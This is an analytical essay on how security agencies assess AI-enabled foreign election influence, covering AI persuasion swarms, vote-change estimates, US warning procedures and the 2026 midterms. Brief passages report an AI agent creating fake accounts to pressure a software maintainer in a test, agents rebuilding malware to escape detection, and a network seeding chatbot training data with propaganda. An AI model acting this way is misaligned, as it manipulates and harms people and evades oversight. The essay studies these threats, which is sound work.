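Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in his annual speech of October 2025 that states were using AI to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks, according to NewsX (2025). The technology trade association techUK's summary, *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, adds that they were using it to spread propaganda across Western countries. McCallum also said MI5 needed to examine future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems". LBC (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem, and that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

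McCallum warned about states using AI when he spoke about elections, and separately about autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. An agent that chose to run a persuasion campaign by itself would combine the two threats. Mythos 5 came close to this in the July test, when it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reported that McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) listed AI beside hostile states and terrorists. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) instead presented AI as something that could strengthen all the other threats. The new centre can study systems that act without a sponsor if AI is a separate threat, but those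 systems have no obvious place in its work if AI only strengthens existing enemies.

Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess criticized the speech at the time, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) that it "only scratched the surface" of the danger from algorithm-driven echo chambers. They were concerned about recommendation systems, which can isolate people even if nobody runs a fake account. An assessment could therefore cover AI agents thoroughly and still miss this problem.

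European officials have been more direct about influence operations. The day before the 2026 US assessment came out, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said "AI has taken cognitive warfare to the next level", as Defense One reported. Her diplomatic service had found AI-related techniques in about a quarter of the incidents it recorded in 2025. That figure measures how often investigators saw AI in use, but not how many people an operator needed or how much of the work AI did alone.

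Chinese and Russian officials mostly describe themselves as the targets. In 2026 China's minister of state security accused hostile forces of using generative AI to fabricate political rumours. Russian officials proposed restricting foreign AI systems to protect "traditional values". In the Russian case the threat is the model itself, because an ordinary chatbot can give unwelcome answers without anyone running a campaign. MI5's warning about autonomous systems also describes a threat that needs no hostile operator, but the Russian concern does not involve an agent that pursues a goal.

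| Source | What officials warned about | Tests it clearly meets |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2024 | Russian operators building fake news sites with AI | AI as a tool of influence |
| MI5, 2025 | States using AI to manipulate elections; autonomous systems that evade oversight | AI as a tool of influence; agents without a sponsor, but not in connection with influence |
| EU diplomatic service, 2026 | AI techniques in about a quarter of recorded incidents | AI as a tool of influence; scale, in part |
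| Chinese Ministry of State Security, 2026 | Hostile forces fabricating rumours with AI | AI as a tool of influence |
| Russian proposals, 2026 | Foreign models undermining national values | AI as a source of influence, without an operator |

The table lists only the tests that each source clearly meets. News reports and extracts can show that an official raised a subject, but a subject's absence from them is weak evidence that the official didn't raise it.

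NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept is a military concept, not a threat assessment, so it does not belong in this comparison. It does treat machines as possible targets of an attack, which is a different danger from machines that persuade people. An AI agent could be involved in either, by writing to voters on behalf of a hostile state or by reading false reports the state had written for it.

### The case for expecting AI swarms

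The most detailed public argument about persuasion agents comes from researchers. Schroeder and 21 colleagues, including computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, published it in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents keep stable identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

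The personas-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 did not fully meet this definition, mainly because there is no public evidence that it adapted by learning which messages worked.

Schroeder and colleagues describe several ways a swarm could harm a democracy, which they present as conditional. The main one is false consensus. Agents spread a claim through different communities and like one another's posts, so that each community seems to have reached the same view independently. People often judge what is reasonable by what others appear to think, so some may change their minds without seeing any new evidence.

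False consensus also damages a group's judgement. Suppose 100 residents each estimate how many of their neighbours support a new tax, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 2 points (20/√100). But if a quarter of the variance in their errors comes from fake comments they have all read, the average is typically wrong by √(0.25 × 20² + 0.75 × 20²/100), or about 10 points. Asking 10,000 residents would barely help, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

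Swarms can also do harm without persuading anyone. They could send coordinated abuse to a politician, journalist or dissident, with each message written for that person and adjusted to the replies. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone found out that the accounts were fake. Operators might welcome exposure, because people who know that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

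Influence operations can also target AI models. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network already floods the web with material that developers may later use to train chatbots. They cite the network's articles appearing on hundreds of domains with poor interfaces and few human visitors. That pattern fits an operation aimed at web crawlers, but it fits equally well with a contractor who was paid per article and did not care about readers. Operators may not need to wait for a new model, since chatbots in the Talarico case repeated a false accusation that was only days old.

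### Limited persuasion, scarce accounts and scarce attention

Sceptics can point out that persuasion is hard. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result themselves, as an example of the limits of human operators, who were expensive, slow and unable to test many messages. But people who saw more of the campaign's posts did not change their views more, which suggests that more posts of the same kind would not have worked. This evidence applies less to agents that hold conversations, since conversations moved opinions in experiments.

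Operators also need accounts, so platforms could demand stronger proof that a real person is behind each one. Schroeder and colleagues consider this among the most promising defences and suggest passkeys, cryptographic proofs of identity and symbolic subscription fees. They also warn that millions of people have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need anonymity. A fee of one dollar a month would cost an operator with 500 personas $500 a month, which a state would hardly notice, although the payments would leave records for investigators. The illegal supply of accounts can also be large. A police operation in 2025 broke up a network behind 49 million fake ones.

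Fake accounts raise the engagement figures that attract advertisers, but users may leave a platform if too much of what they read is fake. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep fake activity at a tolerable level rather than try to eliminate it. They propose refusing to pay for content spread by swarms and publishing audited figures on bot traffic.

Attention is a harder limit. The Rybar tweets suggest that reach depends largely on follower counts, and a swarm of new accounts starts with almost no followers. The swarm can comment under popular posts or message people directly, but people still have to respond. This limit matters much less when the swarm has one target. If 500 personas each sent 20 messages a day to the same local election official, the official would receive 10,000 a day and could not ignore them all.

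The claim that swarms will improve themselves by running "millions" of small experiments also needs qualifying. To distinguish a message that changes 4% of minds from one that changes 3%, with 80% power and a 5% error rate, an operator would need about 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 × (2.8/0.01)², or 5,300 completed conversations for each message. An operation that completed 60,000 conversations a month could make five such comparisons a month, and only if it could see whether each person had changed their mind. Likes and clicks give faster feedback, but a message that attracts clicks may not change anyone's opinion, as the petition experiments found with signatures.

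Better AI models weaken some of these objections more than others. In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues had to argue mainly from research prototypes and trends. Agents have since become much more capable, as the July test of Mythos 5 and the malware that agents rebuilt to escape detection showed. Limits on agents' planning, memory and persistence are therefore no longer strong reasons to doubt that they could run a campaign. A campaign would still need trusted accounts, willing listeners and reliable feedback.

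No state is yet known to have let AI agents run an influence campaign on their own, and in March 2026 the US agencies could reasonably have treated this as a future possibility. The evidence since then makes it harder to justify leaving it out of the 2027 assessment.

### A campaign in numbers

None of these assessments estimates how many votes a swarm could change. The rough calculation below uses only invented inputs to show what such an estimate would need.

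| Step | Assumption | Reason for caution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 500 | Five times as many as in the 2025 personas-for-hire service | 500 |
| Conversations per persona each day | 20 | Platforms may block accounts that write to so many strangers | 10,000 a day |
| Length of campaign | 30 days | Some accounts would not survive that long | 300,000 |
| Share completed by real voters | 20% | Nobody has published a measured rate | 60,000 |
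| Share of those voters who change their view | 3% | Experiments usually measure movement on a scale, not people who switch sides | 1,800 |

In a country with 30 million voters, 1,800 people are 0.006% of the electorate, too few to affect any but the closest national result. In a district with 50,000 voters, they would be 3.6%, which could decide many races.

The district figure is impossible because it would require 60,000 different people to complete a conversation in a district with only 50,000 voters. If every voter completed one conversation and further conversations had no effect, 1,500 people (3%) would change their view. Reaching everyone is unrealistic, though. If the personas reached one voter in ten, 150 people (0.3%) would change their view. Even if all 150 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 300 votes, or 0.6 points. That could still decide a very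 close race, but the effect of concentrating a campaign on a small district is limited by the number of people who live there and are willing to talk.

The national result depends heavily on two percentages that nobody knows.

| Share of 300,000 conversations completed | 1% of those voters change their view | 3% change their view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 people | 90 people |
| 5% | 150 people | 450 people |
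| 20% | 600 people | 1,800 people |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. Persuasion also faded in the experiments, and at the same rate only about 600 to 720 of the 1,800 people would still hold their new view a month after the conversations. The calculation leaves out replies from the other side and people who already agreed with the campaign but voted because of it.

Under the same generous assumptions, changing the minds of half a percent of the national electorate, or 150,000 people, would take 25 million conversations and about 42,000 personas. If each paid worker could handle 40 conversations a day, the operator would need about 21,000 workers. AI agents would remove most of that labour cost, but the operator would still need the accounts, and five million voters would have to complete a conversation with a stranger.

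In this example, uncertainty about how many people finish a conversation changes the estimate by a factor of 20, while uncertainty about how many are persuaded changes it by a factor of three. Platforms hold records that could reduce the larger uncertainty. An agency that obtained completion rates from even a few exposed networks could estimate scale far better than any assessment published so far, without judging how anyone voted.

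## How agencies decide when to warn the public or respond

Officials usually have to decide what to do about a campaign before anyone knows whether it has worked. In June 2024 an official at ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, said it was "impossible to measure" whether an exposed campaign had succeeded, according to *Spy agencies’ foreign influence hub says it is issuing more private warnings* (The Record, 2024). The rules for responding therefore depend on other evidence, mainly about who is behind a campaign and what it targets.

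| Response | What officials need | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Credible, specific foreign intelligence | Senior officials from several agencies | US notices to political campaigns and companies in 2023–24 |
| Public warning | The same, and agreement that publicity would help | Heads of agencies and departments | Threatening emails to American voters in 2020, which officials blamed on Iranian hackers |
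| Sanctions | Evidence linking a person or organisation to the campaign | Governments | The EU's 2023 sanctions on the Social Design Agency |
| Seizure of websites | Probable cause that someone broke a particular law | A judge | The 32 Doppelgänger domains |

None of these responses requires proof that a campaign changed anyone's mind, and governments can combine them. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, approved of the US government's use of indictments, sanctions, website takedowns and publicity against a Russian campaign, but argued that no country could stop such campaigns alone. It proposed a formal mechanism that would oblige democracies to help one another.

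### Influence, interference and coercion

US agencies treat interference as the more serious category and have defined it in at least two ways. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) describes it as an effort to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold an election. An older definition covers any foreign influence that targets the technical side of a vote, including voter registration.

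The difference became important in July 2026, when President Trump declassified documents about China and American voter records. In a fact sheet, the White House (2026) said that China and its proxies had "bought, stole, or hacked" registration data on as many as 220 million Americans. It quoted the older definition and concluded that targeting voter data counts as interference.

This reading has some support, since the definition mentions voter registration. But registration data is often public or for sale, and a foreign service that buys a list to study public opinion hasn't affected anyone's ability to vote. Under the 2024 definition, even using the list to choose targets for propaganda would be influence rather than interference. Deleting names from the official roll would be interference under both definitions.

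Defense One's *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (2026) reported that the documents suggest China used the data for identity matching and political analysis, but do not show that it altered voter rolls or ballots. The documents also bear on an older dispute over the assessment of the 2020 election, in which the National Intelligence Officer for Cyber dissented from the majority and concluded that China had taken some steps to hurt Trump's chances. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, supported the dissent and cited an ombudsman's finding that analysts had used terms inconsistently. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026) pointed out the day before Trump's speech that the dissenter still agreed there was "no information suggesting China tried to interfere with election processes".

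International law draws a similar line. It forbids a state to intervene in another's internal affairs, but the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive. Coercion means forcing a state's decision on a matter it has the right to decide freely, such as who governs it. Changing the vote count is coercive because it replaces the voters' choice with someone else's. Voters remain free to ignore a fake article, so most influence operations don't count as coercion.

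Some cases are closer to coercion. In 2024, bomb threats briefly stopped voting at two polling places in Georgia, and the state's top election official said they were of Russian origin, according to PolitiFact. The threats were not credible, but they worked by intimidation, and people who could not wait might have lost their chance to vote. Some lawyers argue that deception on a large enough scale also takes away free choice. That argument would be easier to make if investigators could show how many people a campaign had deceived.

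A government that can't show coercion may still expose a campaign, expel diplomats or impose most kinds of sanctions, because those acts are lawful anyway. It would find it harder to justify a normally illegal response, such as disabling servers in the other country. NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5 of its founding treaty, has an even higher threshold because it concerns armed attack. Fake accounts alone would not normally qualify, though an ally might face them alongside sabotage or military force.

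### The American notification framework

The first Trump administration released a framework for deciding when to tell people about foreign election activity, as CyberScoop reported at the time, and the Biden administration kept it. It supplements the ordinary rules under which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security tell victims that someone has hacked them. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* sets out four steps:

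1. When an agency finds relevant foreign intelligence, ODNI convenes experts from several agencies to judge whether it is credible.
2. If it is, a second group of senior officials, including some from the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, considers whether to notify anyone.
3. If the group recommends a private notice, the FBI or Homeland Security delivers it to the target.
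4. If the group recommends a public notice, the director of national intelligence convenes the heads of nine departments and agencies, including the State Department, the CIA and the FBI, to make the decision.

Officials weigh the risk to intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether a notice would make the operation less effective. The framework bars partisan considerations and any intention to censor or discourage political speech.

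In practice, officials in 2024 also considered whether a threat was "severe", which The Record described as a subjective judgement. A decision usually took about a week, or less than 24 hours if the threat was imminent. By June 2024, the process had led to one public warning, about the Iranian emails in 2020. Officials would not say how many private warnings they had given, so outsiders can't judge how high the threshold for those was.

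The false video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico shows how hard a week-long process is to use. The video appeared on 20 October and spread widely within a day. The evidence was specific, so a warning could have told voters exactly what to disbelieve. But the agencies would have needed their own grounds for thinking a foreign state was responsible, since the public attribution came from a private company. At the usual pace, they would have decided around 27 October, when Texans had been voting for eight days.

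A private notice could have reached the campaign and the social media platforms sooner, but it would not have helped the people who had already seen the video.

### Cutting back the Foreign Malign Influence Center

The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened within ODNI in 2022, handled much of this work. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, cut it back and moved its main functions to other parts of the office.

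ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave two main reasons. The first was redundancy, because the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign influence. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the $700 million it hoped for from the whole reorganisation. That is too little to justify the change by itself, so the case depends on whether the other offices could do the work.

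The second reason was ODNI's accusation that the center and its predecessor had helped the Biden administration suppress free speech. Its main example was the predecessor's coordination with Twitter and other platforms in October 2020, when Trump was still president and shortly before Twitter removed a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. According to ODNI, intelligence officials took part in discussions about how platforms would respond. That is a reasonable cause for concern, but ODNI did not show that any official asked Twitter to remove the story. It said only that the relationship "may have been used" against Americans.

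Republicans in Congress also argued that the center's work suppressed conservatives' speech. A public warning carries less of this risk than a private message to a platform, because everyone can see what the government said and dispute it.

Critics worried that the government would lose its ability to warn the public. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argued that the government had depleted its expertise just before the midterms. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff, and had reduced its training and technical help for local officials. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election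 security* reported that the administration had cut thousands of workers responsible for secure elections.

In spring 2026 ODNI assigned two officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, to the role of election threats executive, which coordinates the agencies' work on elections. Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported that it had been unclear for months whether anyone held the post. An ODNI spokesperson said the office was briefing Congress as thoroughly as in earlier election years, and the two officials told congressional staff they would follow the existing notification framework.

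Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how a warning would reach local officials after the cuts at CISA. Just before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. In 2024 CISA had run a war room to exchange information with states and had updated reporters every few hours. It would be largely absent on election day in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

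The agencies kept producing analysis. However, Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that they delivered a report on threats to the midterms months after its May deadline, and that officials told congressional staff in September they would write two more classified reports before the election but issue no further public warnings. In 2024, agencies had sometimes issued public statements more than once a week.

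The evidence partly supports both sides. ODNI was right that other offices could monitor foreign influence, though the late report raises doubts about how smoothly they took over. The critics were right that the public would hear less, but part of the reason was a decision about what to publish, which more staff would not have changed. Neither side has produced a case from 2026 in which a campaign succeeded for lack of a warning, though such a case would be hard to find even if it existed.

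The officials also said that AI tools had widened the range of groups running influence campaigns to include Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, and others with fewer resources. More small campaigns would mean more decisions about whether to warn. A process that takes a week and may require a meeting of agency heads can't handle many such decisions at once.

### The October 2026 assessment

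In October the agencies sent Congress a classified assessment of threats to the midterms. The public knows about it mainly from what two Democrats, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters on 21 October. They said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and weaken voters' confidence (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said China was making more targeted efforts and that Iran and North Korea were also seeking influence. Neither was precise about how openly Russia was taking sides.

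Himes also said that nothing suggested "either the capability or the intent to do interference". This is consistent with earlier assessments of intent but is probably too strong on capability, because congressional sources had said in September that foreign powers were still probing electoral systems, and in 2020 the agencies had warned that a foreign actor might manipulate vote counting in isolated cases.

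Both lawmakers had a political interest in what they reported. Russian hostility to their party could help them with voters, and they also wanted to establish that nobody had found interference. NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026) reported that both lawmakers expected the president to allege fraud if his party lost, and that Warner thought he might do so by claiming foreign interference. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

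There are still reasons to believe their account. People familiar with the classified review of the 2024 election told Matishak that Russia had run the most significant campaign that year and had favoured Trump. The midterm assessment also went to Republicans on the same committees, who could have contradicted the description. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* that Warner and Himes said their access to intelligence had improved since Jay Clayton replaced Gabbard.

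At least as the lawmakers described it, the assessment would not by itself have justified a public warning under the notification framework. Knowing that Russia wants to spread "chaos" does not help a voter judge a particular post. The agencies' joint statement before the 2024 election was more useful because it reported that Russia-linked groups were making videos and fake articles to discredit the vote. ODNI also released a declassified memorandum, *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), on what foreign states might do between election day and the final result. The classified 2026 assessment may have contained similar details.

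### After the vote

Six days after Republicans lost heavily in the 3 November midterms, Trump asked on social media whether anyone believed the election had been honest, according to Schneid (2026) in *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*. He complained about large batches of early votes and wrote, "It's all about the machines", without explaining what he meant. Schneid describes the fraud claims as unsubstantiated. Trump does not accuse a foreign state in the remarks she quotes.

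Warner and Himes had sought assurances that Clayton and Ratcliffe, now the CIA's director, would be available on election day in case the president made unsubstantiated claims of foreign interference. Himes said he could then at least tell television viewers that no briefing supported the accusation. An assessment that finds no interference can therefore be as useful to the public as one that finds a threat, but only if people hear about it from someone they trust, and many Republicans would probably discount a denial from a Democrat like Himes.

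The agencies' own findings take longer. A 2018 executive order requires ODNI to assess foreign influence and interference within 45 days of a federal election. If the order remains in force, the deadline for the 2026 midterms is 18 December, so the lack of an official finding in early December means little. A separate law requires the agencies to publish as much of the assessment as they safely can, but they have been slow to do so. They published the public version for the 2022 midterms in December 2023, and had still not published the one for 2024 by late September 2026.

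### Annulling an election

Romania went much further and annulled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few had expected to win, came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024. In early December the president declassified intelligence files that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. The Constitutional Court issued its ruling annulling the vote two days later, and Romanians voted again in May 2025.

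The files were evidence that somebody had organised support for Georgescu, and they suggested that a foreign state was involved. They did not show how many people had voted for him because of the campaign. A court can reasonably annul an election when candidates or their backers break the rules badly enough, just as a sports body can disqualify an athlete for doping without proving that the drug decided the race. But the court must be able to show who broke the rules, so attribution matters much more for an annulment than for a warning.

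A mistaken public warning is also easier to correct than a mistaken annulment. If a government wrongly warns that a video is foreign, it can publish a correction, although it may lose some trust. A court that wrongly annuls an election takes a decision away from millions of voters, and a second vote held months later can't restore the first. Evidence strong enough for a public warning may therefore be far too weak to justify an annulment.

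### When a warning does harm

A warning can spread the claim it is meant to counter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fake video shows election workers burning ballots, and one in ten viewers believes it. A public warning reaches all two million people in the state, and half of the believers change their minds. But 0.5% of the people who had never heard of the video now suspect that someone did burn ballots.

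| People who saw the video | Believers before the warning | Believers corrected | New doubters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 more people misled |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 fewer people misled |

Under these assumptions, the warning helps only if more than about 182,000 people have seen the video. If the warning creates new doubts in 0.1% of people instead of 0.5%, the threshold falls to about 39,000. For a campaign that few people have noticed, such as the International Burke Institute's, a private notice to platforms and targets would probably be safer. The framework's test is whether a notice would make an operation less effective, and this calculation also includes how many people would first learn of the claim from the government.

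The wording of a warning also matters. According to Himes, Russia's message in 2026 included "don't trust your institutions, voting machines". An official who announces only that foreign powers are attacking the election repeats part of that message. A better warning would say which video is fake, that its makers are trying to influence voters, and that nobody has found evidence of tampering with the count. Calling the purchase of voter lists "interference" makes that last reassurance harder to give, because people may take the word to mean that someone changed votes.

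Even an accurate warning can look partisan. If Russia supports one party, telling voters about it will help the other, and the framework's ban on partisan motives can't prevent that. Officials can reduce suspicion by setting the criteria before the campaign, applying them to every country and having career staff make the initial judgement. The 2024 process did some of this.

Publishing nothing also has drawbacks. Voters still hear about foreign campaigns from technology companies, research firms, and politicians who describe classified briefings selectively. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that foreign states could have "significant influence" on a congressional district or state race, even if they couldn't decide a national one. Local officials are also least likely to have an intelligence agency they can contact in those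 smaller races.
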